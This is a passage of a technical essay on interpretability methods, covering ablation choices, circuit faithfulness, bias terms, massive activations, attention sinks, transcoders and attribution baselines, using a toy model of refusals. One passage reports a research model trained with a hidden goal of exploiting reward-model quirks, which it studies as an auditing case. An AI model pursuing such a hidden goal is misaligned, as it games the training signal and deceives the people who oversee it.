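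Optimal and counterfactual ablation gave more similar results. The counterfactual prompts were the same sentences with other names. For the median component, the effect under optimal ablation was 88.9% of the effect under counterfactual ablation. The two methods also ranked the components similarly, with a correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 between zero and counterfactual ablation. Their results differed much more for components with large effects. The mean effect across all components was 0.0035 under optimal ablation and 0.0296 under counterfactual ablation. One likely reason is that a component that carries names passes on a wrong name when its value comes from another prompt, which adds a false answer as well as removing the right one.

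The choice also affects how researchers judge a *circuit*, a small part of a network that they think performs a task. They typically test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the original behaviour survives. In 2023, Wang and colleagues worked out a circuit by hand for the sentences about Mary and John. Under mean, resample and counterfactual ablation, Li and Janson's automatic search found smaller circuits with at least 84% less error than the hand-built one. The hand-built circuit looks much closer to the best under optimal ablation, where the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less error.

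*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) retested the same circuit. Wang and colleagues had used mean ablation and found that the circuit preserved 87% of the model's preference for the right name. Miller and colleagues varied the replacement value, the token positions, and whether they ablated whole components or single connections. Depending on the combination, scores ranged from below zero to above 100%. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, whose scores rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean. Miller and colleagues also compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same combination of choices.

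### A circuit that changes with the ablation

Nobody knows the correct circuit in a trained network in advance, so it is hard to say which of these conflicting scores is right. Miller and colleagues therefore also studied two tiny transformers that other researchers had compiled from short programs. One outputs, at each position in a string, the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x.

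The circuit for this program depends on the type of ablation. A connection from the input to an attention head carries several kinds of information, but the head uses only the position of each character. Positions are the same in every string, because the first character is always in position one. Resampling replaces the connection's value with its value on another string, which leaves the position information unchanged, so the connection is not part of the circuit. Zero ablation destroys that information, so under this method the connection is part of the circuit.

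This difference went unnoticed in an earlier study, which tested three automatic circuit-finding methods against a list of correct connections that assumed zero ablation. The methods used or approximated resampling, and none recovered the whole list. When Miller and colleagues used the list that is correct for resampling, and adapted two of the methods to test single connections, all three recovered it perfectly. They conclude that the ablation "partly determines the task". Under zero ablation, the task includes working out the positions, which are already given under resampling.

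Resampling and mean ablation can easily miss a driven default. In the toy model, both methods replace the constant 2 with 2, which changes nothing. Replacing it with zero gives D = −5k, which is never above zero, so the model stops declining altogether.

The same problem could arise with the conversation features that excite Haiku's "can't answer" features. If a researcher replaced the conversation features with their averages over conversations, most of the push towards declining would remain, and the features might look unimportant. To detect the push, the researcher would need to use zero ablation or a reference class that includes text where the conversation features are inactive. Either option could still cause spoofing by leading the model to treat a conversation as ordinary text.

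### Two robustness checks from 2026

Researchers can test whether a conclusion depends on the replacement by repeating the experiment with a different one. Two studies from 2026 did this, and the results differed.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) investigated whether language models use different circuits for common and rare words. They studied five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on the task of copying a word from earlier in a sequence. They extracted a circuit for each of four word-frequency bands and for a mixed control set. Each band's circuit contained some connections that the other circuits lacked. To test whether these connections were specialised, the researchers added them to the core that all the circuits shared and compared the accuracy gain on the connections' own band with the gain on the other sets.

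Under resampling, the connections helped their own band slightly more, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points, and this advantage was statistically significant in every model (p ≤ 0.028). Under zero ablation, the advantage was at most 1.2 points and slightly negative in two models. Under mean ablation, it was not significant in any model (p ≥ 0.093). Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the advantage probably came from resampling rather than from specialised computation.

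The two extra tests support this conclusion less firmly than the p-values suggest. Under zero ablation, the three largest models fell to near chance, leaving little room for an advantage to appear. Under mean ablation, the estimated advantage in those models was 5 to 7 points, larger than under resampling but too uncertain to be significant. The shared core had also nearly stopped working in those models, so the gains started from near zero. The researchers have other evidence that the circuits perform the same computation, including successful swaps of internal states between bands. The ablations alone show that an effect can be statistically reliable with one replacement and undetectable with two others, but they don't show which replacement is right.

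The conclusions of *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* held under both zero and mean ablation. The study first zeroed circuits for six tasks in five models. When the circuits consisted of whole attention heads and MLP layers, ablating a task's own circuit harmed the task about as much as ablating another task's circuit. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks. Mean ablation produced very similar drops in accuracy, which correlated with those from zero ablation at 0.97 for whole components and at 0.80 or 0.86 for neurons, depending on how the researchers had found the circuits.

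With one of the two search methods, the additional harm from ablating a task's own circuit was 0.7 percentage points for whole components under zero ablation and 1.6 under mean ablation. For neurons, it was 29.4 and 36.1 points. A contrast this large can remain visible after a change of method that would hide an advantage of two or three points.

Drops in accuracy are weak evidence about defaults because they show only that the model stopped giving the right answer. A model that declined every question under zero ablation and guessed wrongly on every question under mean ablation would lose the same accuracy both times. To test for a default, researchers would have to record what the model outputs under each replacement and compare the results.

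### Compensation by later layers

Ablating one component can also change what the rest of the network does. McGrath and colleagues, cited by Bayat Makou and colleagues, found that when they ablated important attention heads, other heads compensated by contributing more. They called this the Hydra effect. Wang and colleagues saw similar backup heads in the GPT-2 circuit for completing names.

Compensation can make an important component look irrelevant. Suppose the toy model had a backup that subtracted 5 from D for a known name whenever k was zero. If we zeroed k on a question about Michael Jordan, D would stay at −3 and the model would still answer. We might wrongly conclude that recognition has no effect on refusals, or that the model answers by default. If we ablated the backup as well, D would be 2 and the model would decline. The output after a single ablation may therefore reflect compensation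 more than the role of the ablated component. Researchers can check whether later components become more active after the ablation and, if so, ablate them together with the original component.

### Whether optimal ablation gives a neutral value

Someone who wants to define defaults by removal could accept all this but argue that only optimal ablation should count. Li and Janson call it canonical "in a certain sense", and it avoids one of the main objections to zero ablation. In the toy model, the best constant gives the same D whether the model stores familiarity or unfamiliarity.

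Their argument is convincing for the question they set out to answer, which is how well a model could perform a chosen task without a given component. Answering it requires the constant that harms performance least, and they prove that no other total ablation does less harm. This is a separate question from what the model does by default, because the best constant depends on the task's inputs and on the measure of loss. A different set of inputs can give a different constant for the same model.

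In the toy model, the best constant makes the ablated model decline exactly as often as the original does on average. The apparent default is therefore the more frequent behaviour, which the researcher could have found by counting refusals. In a real language model the match would be looser, because other components also carry information about each question. The method would still select the constant that best reproduces the model's usual behaviour on the chosen inputs, so it would tend towards the frequency default.

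The best constant may not be neutral either. Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation reduces spoofing but does not eliminate it, because a component that normally carries exact information may have no value that means "don't know". The original toy model has no such value because its threshold is sharp. Any k below 0.4 acts like an unknown name, and any other k acts like a known one. Li and Janson also outline a version for components that sort inputs into a few classes, with one constant for each class. For the toy model those constants would be 0 and 1, and neither is more neutral than the other.

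A search for the least damaging constant might find one that activates mechanisms the network does not normally use for the task. Li and Janson think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste capacity. But the backup heads in GPT-2 suggest that some spare capacity exists, so the possibility is worth checking in each case.

Training can give a network a neutral value. In *dropout*, developers set randomly chosen components to zero during training, so the network learns to produce reasonable outputs without them. Zero then indicates missing information, and Li and Janson accept that zero ablation measures deletion accurately in such a network. The removal default has a clear meaning here because the network has learned how to respond when the component is off. Researchers cannot add this property to a finished model and still study the same network. Retraining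 with dropout would probably spread the computation over more components, and the new network's default might differ from the original's.

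## Bias terms and other constant signals

In the toy model D = 2 − 5k, the constant 2 is a bias term, and the model declines unless recognition of a name outweighs it. One could define any network's default the same way, as the output its bias terms produce when the input contributes nothing. Unlike ablation, this definition seems to need no replacement value, because a researcher can read the bias terms from the network's parameters.

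### The output at zero

A linear layer computes Wx + b, so its output for x = 0 is b. Whether b is a default depends on what a zero input means, and that depends on how earlier parts of the network encode their information. Suppose those parts add a constant c to every x, and the layer's bias changes from b to b − Wc to compensate:

W(x + c) + (b − Wc) = Wx + b

The layer still gives the same output for every original input, but its bias, and therefore its output at zero, is now b − Wc.

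The toy model could store 0 for a recognised name and −1 for an unrecognised one, instead of 1 and 0. Here c is −1, and the compensation turns the bias from 2 into −3:

D = −3 − 5k′, where k′ = k − 1

This is the version of the model that records unfamiliarity, apart from a change of sign. It makes the same decisions as the original, but its bias term, taken alone, favours answering.

This trade is exact only where one linear step directly follows another. Most current language models rescale the residual stream before each layer uses it, so adding a constant to the stream would also change the scale. Where the trade is exact, the network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer one version's zero to the other's.

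Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, used the same shift to test methods that score each pixel of an image by its importance to a classifier. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and made a second network for the shifted images, changing only the first-layer biases to compensate. The two networks gave identical answers, with 98.3% accuracy.

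Methods based only on the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly, gave the same explanation for both networks. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel's value gave different explanations, because a black pixel is 0 in the first network's input, and so receives no importance, but −1 in the second's. Methods that compare the image with a reference image, such as integrated gradients, gave the same explanation for both networks with some reference images but not with others.

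Kindermans and colleagues could even choose the explanation in advance. They drew a cat and calculated the shift that would make gradient times pixel value reproduce the drawing for one digit. They limited the shift to 0.3 per pixel so the digit stayed visible. Several methods then produced a cat as the explanation for recognising a digit. The only attribution method that was unaffected takes its reference from how the data vary, so an added constant cancels out. Normalising the data first would also protect many of the methods against such shifts, but Kindermans and colleagues expect this to fail for other transformations.

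### A separate share for the biases

The methods in that test divide the output among the inputs alone. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, argue that this cannot work in general. Even a linear model with 100 inputs has 101 parameters, 100 weights and a bias, so 100 importance scores cannot describe it completely. Their full-gradient method gives the biases a share of their own:

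f(x) = Σ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σ bⱼ · ∂f/∂bⱼ

The left-hand sum is the inputs' share and the right-hand sum is the biases'. The equation is exact for networks whose only nonlinear function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

In the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the biases inside and outside the ReLU both equal 1. At x = 2, the ReLU outputs zero and f is 1. A small change in x has no effect, so the method attributes the whole output to the outer bias. At x = 0.5, the output is 0.5. The method attributes 0.5 to the input, 1 to the outer bias and −1 to the inner bias, so the biases' combined share is zero. The biases' values are the same in both cases, but their combined share changes because the input determines whether the ReLU is active. That share is therefore not a fixed baseline that the input adds to.

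The shift also changes the full-gradient method's attributions. For a known name in the original toy model, recognition receives −5 and the bias receives 2. In the version that stores recognition as 0, recognition receives 0 and the bias receives −3. Both sets of attributions sum to D = −3. The method accurately measures what the biases contribute to a particular version of the network, but it can't determine which version has the right zero.

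Srinivas and Fleuret widen the term "bias" to cover any part of the output that the input gradient leaves out. This includes the running averages that some image networks store in their normalisation layers, which they found were often much larger than the explicit biases. It also includes a remainder from smooth nonlinear functions such as SiLU, which is common in language models. At an input of 1, SiLU outputs about 0.73 and has a slope of about 0.93, so subtracting the slope times the input leaves a remainder of about −0.20. This remainder changes with the input, so it counts as a bias only under their wider definition.

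In practice, the exact total can be lost. The 2024 review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* notes that the version for image networks discards the bias gradients of the fully connected layers and enlarges the remaining maps to the size of the image.

### Language models without bias terms

Many current language models have few explicit biases or none. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, set out the equations of Meta's Llama family, whose design strongly influenced later open models such as Qwen and Mistral. Its MLP layers compute

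MLP(h) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The equation has no counterpart to b₁ and b₂ in the standard MLP layer, and the attention layers have no added constants either.

SiLU of zero is zero, so a layer of this kind outputs zero when its input is zero. If the residual stream started at zero, it would stay zero through every layer, and all the logits would be zero too. Llama 3 8B would then give each of its 128,256 tokens the same probability. By the definition based on bias terms, its default would be a random token rather than a refusal or an answer.

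No text produces this state, because every token starts the stream with its own vector. Models of this kind can still carry signals that stay nearly the same across texts, but they have to compute those signals.

### Very large activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes one such signal in the residual streams of models including Llama 2. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the median activation magnitude in a middle layer is about 0.2, while the largest is about 2,600. At most four of the roughly 40,000 activations for a short text are this extreme. They always occupy the same two dimensions of the stream and appear only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

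These values vary little between texts. Over 100 long texts, the largest activation in the 7B model had a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141. In the 13B model, the standard deviation was about 1% of the mean. To test whether the activations matter, Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced them at the layer where they first appear, once with zero and once with their means. The table gives the average accuracy on five benchmarks and the perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text.

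| Replacement | Accuracy, Llama 2 7B | Accuracy, Llama 2 13B | Perplexity on WikiText, Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.95% | 71.94% | 4.88 |
| Zero | 36.75% | 37.50% | 5,729 |
| Mean | 68.94% | 71.92% | 4.88 |

Setting the massive activations to zero harmed the models, but setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero did not. Replacing the massive activations with their means also did no harm, so mean ablation alone would not have revealed their importance. The models therefore depend on the massive activations, but not on the small differences in their values between texts. Sun, Chen and colleagues conclude that the massive activations act as biases.

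Sun, Canziani and colleagues later explained how a network without bias terms produces a nearly constant value. They tried every token in the vocabularies of seven Llama and Qwen models. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of these tokens produced massive activations when placed first in a text, but they rarely did so in other positions. The first token can attend only to itself, so an attention layer applies the same linear map to it whatever comes afterwards. This map turns the token's vector towards a particular direction, which an early MLP layer greatly amplifies.

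The large values then remain in the stream until a layer near the end adds similar values of the opposite sign. In between, the rescaling step divides the vector by its length, which depends almost entirely on those few values. The result is nearly the same vector for any first token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call such vectors "implicit parameters" of the model.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues assume that SiLU leaves its input nearly unchanged in the amplifying layer. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that only one of the six models they tested approximately fits this assumption. They trace the amplification to a single entry in the layer's input. In Llama 3.2 1B, this entry was 8.8 for the first token of a random sequence and between −0.8 and 1.1 for the other tokens. When they fed the layer random vectors, a large value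 in that entry produced massive activations, but the same value in either of two other entries did not.

In both accounts, the network computes the constant from its input, in particular from the fact that a token comes first. A model can instead keep the constant in its parameters. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model with an extra learned key and value in each attention head, which serve as explicit biases. It performed as well as the standard model and developed no massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7B models with different rescaling steps, and one variant reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 92 with almost no change in perplexity.

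### Attention to the first token

Massive activations usually occur together with *attention sinks*, tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. The first token is the most common sink. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it sometimes receives 20% to 50% of all attention, even if it only marks the beginning of the text. The usual explanation is that an attention head's weights must add up to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant, and the first token is always available.

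The effect on the head's output depends on the first token's value vector, v₀, which is the information the head copies from that token. If A₀ is the share of attention the first token receives, then

head output = A₀v₀ + (1 − A₀) × (weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors)

Sun, Chen and colleagues emphasise the term A₀v₀. In Llama 2 7B, they found that the sink tokens added almost the same vector at every position and on different texts, as a bias would. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) instead follows earlier analyses in treating v₀ as approximately zero. The sink then adds almost nothing to the head's output and acts as a gate on the other tokens. If the first token receives 90% of the attention, the other tokens' contribution shrinks to a tenth of what it would otherwise be.

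A gate of this kind is not constant, because A₀ depends on the text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested the idea by training models with explicit gates on their attention layers. Their measure of how common sinks are was 46.0% in the ordinary model, 4.5% with gates that respond to the current state of the stream, and 42.2% with fixed gates. A fixed gate could have replaced a constant signal, so the small drop with fixed gates suggests that sinks mainly do something that depends on the input. Training only on predictions with a long preceding text also made sinks rare, but massive activations grew several times larger in most of those models. The two are therefore separable, and massive activations are the better candidate for a bias.

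The Chinese company MiniMax tried giving its model a learned sink, similar to the one in OpenAI's GPT-OSS. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the learned sink absorbed much of the attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. MiniMax left the learned sink out of its final design. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports a first-token sink in Mamba, a type of model that does not use standard attention. Mamba's design required a different measure of the sink, so the two effects may not be equivalent, but the result suggests that sinks are not fully explained by attention weights having to add up to one.

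*BOS Summary* (2026) mentions a recent argument that sinks carry global information that affects the output. This is easier to understand for sinks on punctuation or image patches later in the sequence, since the first token in a text-only model receives no information from later tokens.

None of these studies connects sinks or massive activations to refusals. A signal that is the same on all text also could not by itself explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer in a conversation but guesses in bare text, because the cause of that difference must change with the format.

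### Features that are constant within one format

Lindsey and colleagues found a clear example of a constant signal, a feature that was active in all 100 of their short test conversations. The test model's hidden goal was to get high scores from *reward models*, the systems that rate a language model's replies during training, by exploiting their known quirks. The feature represents those quirks, and in ordinary text it is active almost only in passages about them.

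When the researchers removed the conversation markers from the same 100 questions and statements, the feature was active on only one. It was a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, and one of the quirks concerns poems. Five related features were each active on 19% to 100% of the conversations but on at most 3% of the texts without markers.

Within conversations, the feature behaves like a bias, because it is always active and does not depend on the question. Across all text it is an ordinary feature that detects a format. The toy model can include such a feature if s is 1 in a conversation and 0 elsewhere:

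D = 2s − 5k

In a conversation, this model behaves the same as the original. In other text, D is never above zero, so the model never declines. Testing only conversations would not show whether the 2 came from a bias term or from the format feature, but testing both kinds of text would.

The conversation features that excite Haiku's "can't answer" features appear to play the role of s. Calling them a bias is therefore reasonable if the reference class is conversations, but wrong if it is text in general.

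The feature was active on 100 of 100 prompts, but this is weaker evidence of a constant than the measurements of massive activations, because it doesn't show how strongly the feature was active each time. If its activation ranged from 0.1 to 10, it would always be present but hardly constant. The feature does affect behaviour. The test model tends to add a verse about the poem itself after writing a poem, and inhibiting the group of quirk features reduced the probability of such a verse from about 48% to about 12%.

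### Constants in dictionaries and transcoders

Researchers usually look for these signals through a dictionary or a transcoder, which can have constants of its own. In *circuit-tracer*, the paper on an open-source library for drawing attribution graphs, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) give the general form:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

output = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the activation vector that the dictionary reads, z lists the activations of its features, and f sets most of them to zero. The encoder bias b_enc makes each feature easier or harder to activate. The decoder bias b_dec is added to the output even when no feature is active.

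Ameisen and colleagues write their transcoder without either bias. Its features have an activation threshold instead. Their activation function, JumpReLU, outputs zero for any total input below the threshold and leaves larger inputs unchanged. A threshold and a bias both determine when a feature becomes active, but they produce different activations. With a total input of 3, a feature with a threshold of 2 has an activation of 3, whereas a ReLU feature with a bias of −2 has an activation of 1.

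A transcoder without a decoder bias has to account for the constant part of an MLP layer's output in another way. It can learn a feature that is active on nearly every input, or it can leave the constant in the *error*, the difference between the layer's true output and the transcoder's version:

true output = sum of the features' outputs + b_dec + error

The same total can be divided in many ways because, by the same shift argument, adding c to b_dec and subtracting it from the error changes nothing in the model. A transcoder for a model with no bias terms, such as Llama 3.2 1B, can still have two bias terms, so a decoder bias need not correspond to any constant among the model's parameters.

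The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues have nodes for features, input tokens, logits and the error, but not for biases. According to their formulas, the transcoder has no biases, so none of its biases are left out. But error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph doesn't show what causes a constant in the error. Errors can also hide more than constants. When the model refused a garbled request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the garbled tokens were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the input to the refusal features.

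The graphs also hold attention patterns fixed at their values for the prompt. They include the information that a head copies from the first token, but not what caused it to attend there. If a sink works mainly as a gate, the graphs omit its most important effect.

The circuit-tracer library uses the same four types of node, although its general formula has both biases. According to its project page, PyPI's *circuit-tracer*, the library computes effects from active features, error nodes and input tokens. If the transcoder's reconstruction of the output includes b_dec, as in the formula, the error does not contain b_dec and no node represents it. The edges into a feature would then add up to its total input minus the effects of the biases.

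Such a graph would be misleading for the toy model. With an unknown name, k is zero and has no edge, and the constant 2 has no node. The graph would show nothing contributing to the score for declining, even though that score is 2 and the model declines. With a known name, it would show a single contribution of −5 to a score of −3. Lindsey and colleagues could see a push towards declining in Haiku because it came from features that are active in conversations.

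Researchers can check for a missing constant by subtracting the sum of a feature's incoming edges from its total input. If the remainder is similar on many prompts, the graph has left out a constant input. To look for constants inside the error nodes, they could average the error vectors over many conversations and measure how strongly the average excites or inhibits the features behind refusals. Repeating the measurement on text without the conversation format would show whether the constant is present whenever the model processes text or only when it acts as an assistant.

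## How the zero point of an attribution turns inhibition into excitation

An attribution graph would depend on the choice of zero point even if it included every constant term. Its edges measure contributions relative to zero activity. With a different zero point, a refusal that seemed to happen because nothing suppressed it can seem to be caused by an unfamiliar name. Researchers met this problem early in work on image classifiers, where they had to decide what it means for part of an image to be absent.

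### Contributions measured from a baseline

People usually assign blame by comparison. To say that ice caused a fall is to say that the person would have stayed upright without it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, apply the same idea to neural networks. A network has no input that simply means "without", so the researcher chooses one, the baseline x′. Their method, *integrated gradients*, moves the input in a straight line from the baseline to its actual value x and accumulates the gradients along the way:

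contribution of xᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

F is the network's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline x′ to 1 at the actual input x, so the integral is the average gradient along the line between them. The inputs' contributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call *completeness*.

In the earlier example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the full-gradient method attributed the whole output at x = 2 to a bias term. Integrated gradients attributes all of it to x if the baseline is 0, where f is 0, and none of it to x if the baseline is 1, where f is already 1.

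DeepLIFT, a method that Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, published at about the same time, also works with differences. The researcher runs the network on a reference input and records the activation t⁰ of each neuron. For the actual input, the method explains only the change in the neuron's activation:

Δt = t − t⁰ = sum of the contributions to t

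Suppose a ReLU neuron has a bias of −10 and receives an input of 10.1, so its output is 0.1. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives the input a contribution of 10.1 and the bias a contribution of −10. DeepLIFT, with a reference input of 0, gives the input a contribution of 0.1. It never assigns importance to a bias term, because the bias is the same for the actual and reference inputs and so can't explain a difference in output.

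The sign of a contribution also depends on the baseline. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) explain in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that, because of completeness, a positive contribution means the input helped raise the output above its value at the baseline, and a negative one means it helped lower it. They prove that each of several sets of axioms singles out integrated gradients from a wide class of methods. These axioms determine how to divide the change in output among the inputs, but they all take the baseline, and therefore the change itself, as given.

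Attribution methods can disagree about how to divide the output among inputs that interact. If the output is the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both, integrated gradients credits the whole output to the input with value 1. The Shapley value, which averages over every order in which the inputs could change, gives each input half. The methods agree on a linear function, because each input's contribution is its weight multiplied by its distance from the baseline. The toy model is linear in k, so these methods give it the same attribution once the baseline is chosen.

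### Choosing a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the output is close to zero, so that the contributions add up to the output itself. They say the baseline should also contain no signal, and suggest a black image for object recognition. If the baseline were instead a picture of a microscope, altered imperceptibly until its score for "elephant" was zero, the attributions would partly reflect the alteration.

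Shrikumar and colleagues advise researchers to ask, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits, they use black, the colour of the background, as the baseline. For DNA, they use the typical frequencies of the four bases, or shuffled copies of the sequence under study. A shuffled copy has the same composition as the original, so comparing the two shows what the order of the bases contributes.

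*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a model that predicts a patient's risk from measurements including blood sugar. If the patient's blood sugar and the baseline are both zero, the difference between them is zero, so blood sugar gets a contribution of zero even though that level would be fatal. Likewise, integrated gradients with a black baseline can't highlight the black parts of a killer whale in an image, and a baseline of any other single colour hides the parts of that colour.

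The alternatives also have drawbacks. The image furthest from the original in pixel values avoids the blind spot but contains a lot of information about the original. A blurred copy gives more weight to fine detail. Random noise can match a pixel by chance, though averaging over many random images helps correct this. Using training images as baselines avoids inventing a kind of noise, but it takes more computation and defines absence by what the data happen to contain.

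Sturmfels and colleagues then compared the baselines on 1,000 images by removing the pixels ranked highest with each baseline and measuring how far the score for the correct class fell. Training images and uniform noise outperformed most of the others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the researchers removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that a test can favour the baseline that represents missing pixels the same way the test does. They reached no conclusion about which baseline is best.

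### Baselines for language models

Text has no obvious counterpart to a black image. Sundararajan and colleagues replaced each word's embedding, the vector that represents it at the network's input, with a vector of zeros. They acknowledge that this is not a valid input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector is the limiting case of an unimportant word. Later researchers have used other baselines as well. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists four options for a model based on RoBERTa: zeros, the embedding of a mask token, the embedding of a padding token, and the mean of all the model's input embeddings. The baseline was again meant to produce an output near zero.

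The zero baseline works badly on current language models. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that integrated gradients assigns nearly all the importance to the earliest tokens, with scores falling roughly exponentially along the text. The paper attributes this to attention sinks and concludes that the method can work only if the path from the baseline stays within the kinds of input the network was trained on.

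Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make the same objection to zeros, random tokens and arbitrary masks. If a network wasn't trained on such inputs, its output shows how it extrapolates, which may have little to do with the missing word's role. To avoid this, they train their model, Steerling-8B, to reconstruct text in which a special mask token has replaced some of the words, so that a masked word is a familiar input. Dropout can similarly give zero a meaning inside a network.

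A trained baseline is an improvement, but its default still depends on the data. Suppose someone masks the name in a question about an athlete's sport. A model that has learned its task well should respond with an average over the names that could have been there, weighted by how likely each is. That average will lean towards answering if most of the names belong to famous athletes, and towards declining if most are obscure. Masking is a legitimate way to find out what the model does without the name, but the result reflects the mix of names in its training text.

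### Inactive features in an attribution graph

The baseline in an attribution graph is built into the formula for an edge, activation times weight, so researchers don't choose one for each prompt. The weight is the gradient of the target's input with respect to the source, and Shrikumar and colleagues point out that multiplying a gradient by an input implicitly uses a baseline of all zeros. A source that is inactive on the prompt is therefore at its baseline, however large its weight.

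Inactive targets are also missing, because the graph displays only active features. This keeps the graphs manageable, because the largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. They acknowledge that this approach assumes only active features matter to the response, and they cite the refusal circuit as a counterexample. To explain why Haiku invents an answer, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the graph omits those features by default.

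A researcher who suspects that a feature was suppressed can add it by hand, but then the graph can no longer be used to explore without a hypothesis. To avoid this, Ameisen and colleagues compared paired prompts, such as the questions about Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin, and examined every feature that was active on at least one of them. They also suggest ablating features one at a time and collecting the inactive features that a single ablation activates, which would not require paired prompts.

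Averaging over many prompts does not solve the problem. The weights between features include many strong connections that never matter, because the two features are never active on the same text. To filter these out, Ameisen and colleagues scale each weight by how often and how strongly the features are active together:

adjusted weight = weight × average(source × target) / average(target)

If a feature for known names always turns off the "can't answer" feature, the two are never active together. The product of their activations is zero on every prompt, and so is the adjusted weight, even if the original weight is −5. The more completely one feature suppresses another, the more this filter hides the connection. Ameisen and colleagues note that the measure handles inhibition poorly, as attribution does in general.

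### The toy model from four baselines

In the toy model D = 2 − 5k, recognition contributes −5(k − k′), where k′ is the baseline value of k. The table shows this contribution for four baselines. The baseline 0.4 makes D zero, as the advice about a neutral output would suggest, and 0.8 is the mean of k when the model recognises 80% of names.

| Baseline k′ | Score at the baseline | Contribution, unknown name (D = 2) | Contribution, known name (D = −3) |
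|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | −5 |
| 0.4 | 0 | +2 | −3 |
| 0.8 | −2 | +4 | −1 |
| 1 | −3 | +5 | 0 |

When the model is asked about an unknown name, recognition is absent. With a baseline of 0, recognition therefore contributes nothing, and the constant 2 accounts for the whole refusal. The natural description is that the model declines by default and that recognition inhibits refusal. With a baseline of 1, the model starts from a score of −3, at which it answers, and the missing recognition adds 5, raising the score to 2. The natural description is then that the model answers by default and that failure to recognise the name excites refusal.

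Both descriptions are accurate. Madsen and colleagues require a faithful attribution to predict the effect of changing the input or an internal variable. The attribution with a baseline of 0 correctly predicts that setting k to 0 would leave the unknown name's score unchanged, and the one with a baseline of 1 correctly predicts that setting k to 1 would lower that score by 5. This kind of test can reveal a wrong weight, but it can't show which baseline to use, because each attribution predicts the effect of a different change.

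In ordinary conversation, the question often sets the baseline. Asking why the model declined to name Batkin's sport when it had just named Jordan's compares the refusal with an answer, which corresponds to k′ = 1. Asking why it answered about Jordan after declining to answer about Batkin compares the answer with a refusal, which corresponds to k′ = 0. Paired prompts work the same way, since each prompt can serve as the reference for the other. They reveal the suppressed features but don't show which prompt is the normal case.

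In every row of the table, the contribution for the unknown name is 5 higher than for the known one. The choice of baseline doesn't affect this difference, because k′ cancels when one contribution is subtracted from the other. It also doesn't affect the scores (2 and −3) or the model's decisions. The sign and size of each contribution do depend on the baseline, as does the prompt on which recognition appears to do nothing.

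### Recoding recognition as unfamiliarity

The same reversal can happen without any deliberate change of baseline, as in the version of the toy model that records unfamiliarity, u = 1 − k:

D = −3 + 5u

The scores are the same as in the original, but the attribution graph now shows u active on the unknown name, with an edge of +5, and inactive on the known name, with no edge. In this graph, unfamiliarity excites refusal, and answering looks like the default. These are the contributions in the last row of the table, because u = 0 in the new code corresponds to k = 1 in the old one.

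A method can avoid this if the baseline changes with the encoding. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn discuss an axiom, *affine scale invariance*, which they explain with temperature. Converting an input from Fahrenheit to Celsius should not change its contribution, provided that the researcher also converts the baseline. Integrated gradients satisfies this axiom. When the baseline k = 0 becomes u = 1, the contributions are still 0 for the unknown name and −5 for the known one.

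Attribution graphs break the axiom because they always measure from zero in the code they are given. Similarly, a day at 10 °C could be described as having "ten degrees of warmth", or fifty in Fahrenheit. Both readings are correct, but neither scale's zero means an absence of warmth.

Reversing a code therefore changes the sign of the weight, from −5 to +5, so an inhibitory source becomes excitatory. If the baseline stays at the same physical state, the distance from the baseline also changes sign, and the two changes cancel, leaving the contribution unchanged. In a graph they do not cancel, because the baseline moves to a different state.

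### Reference points away from the origin

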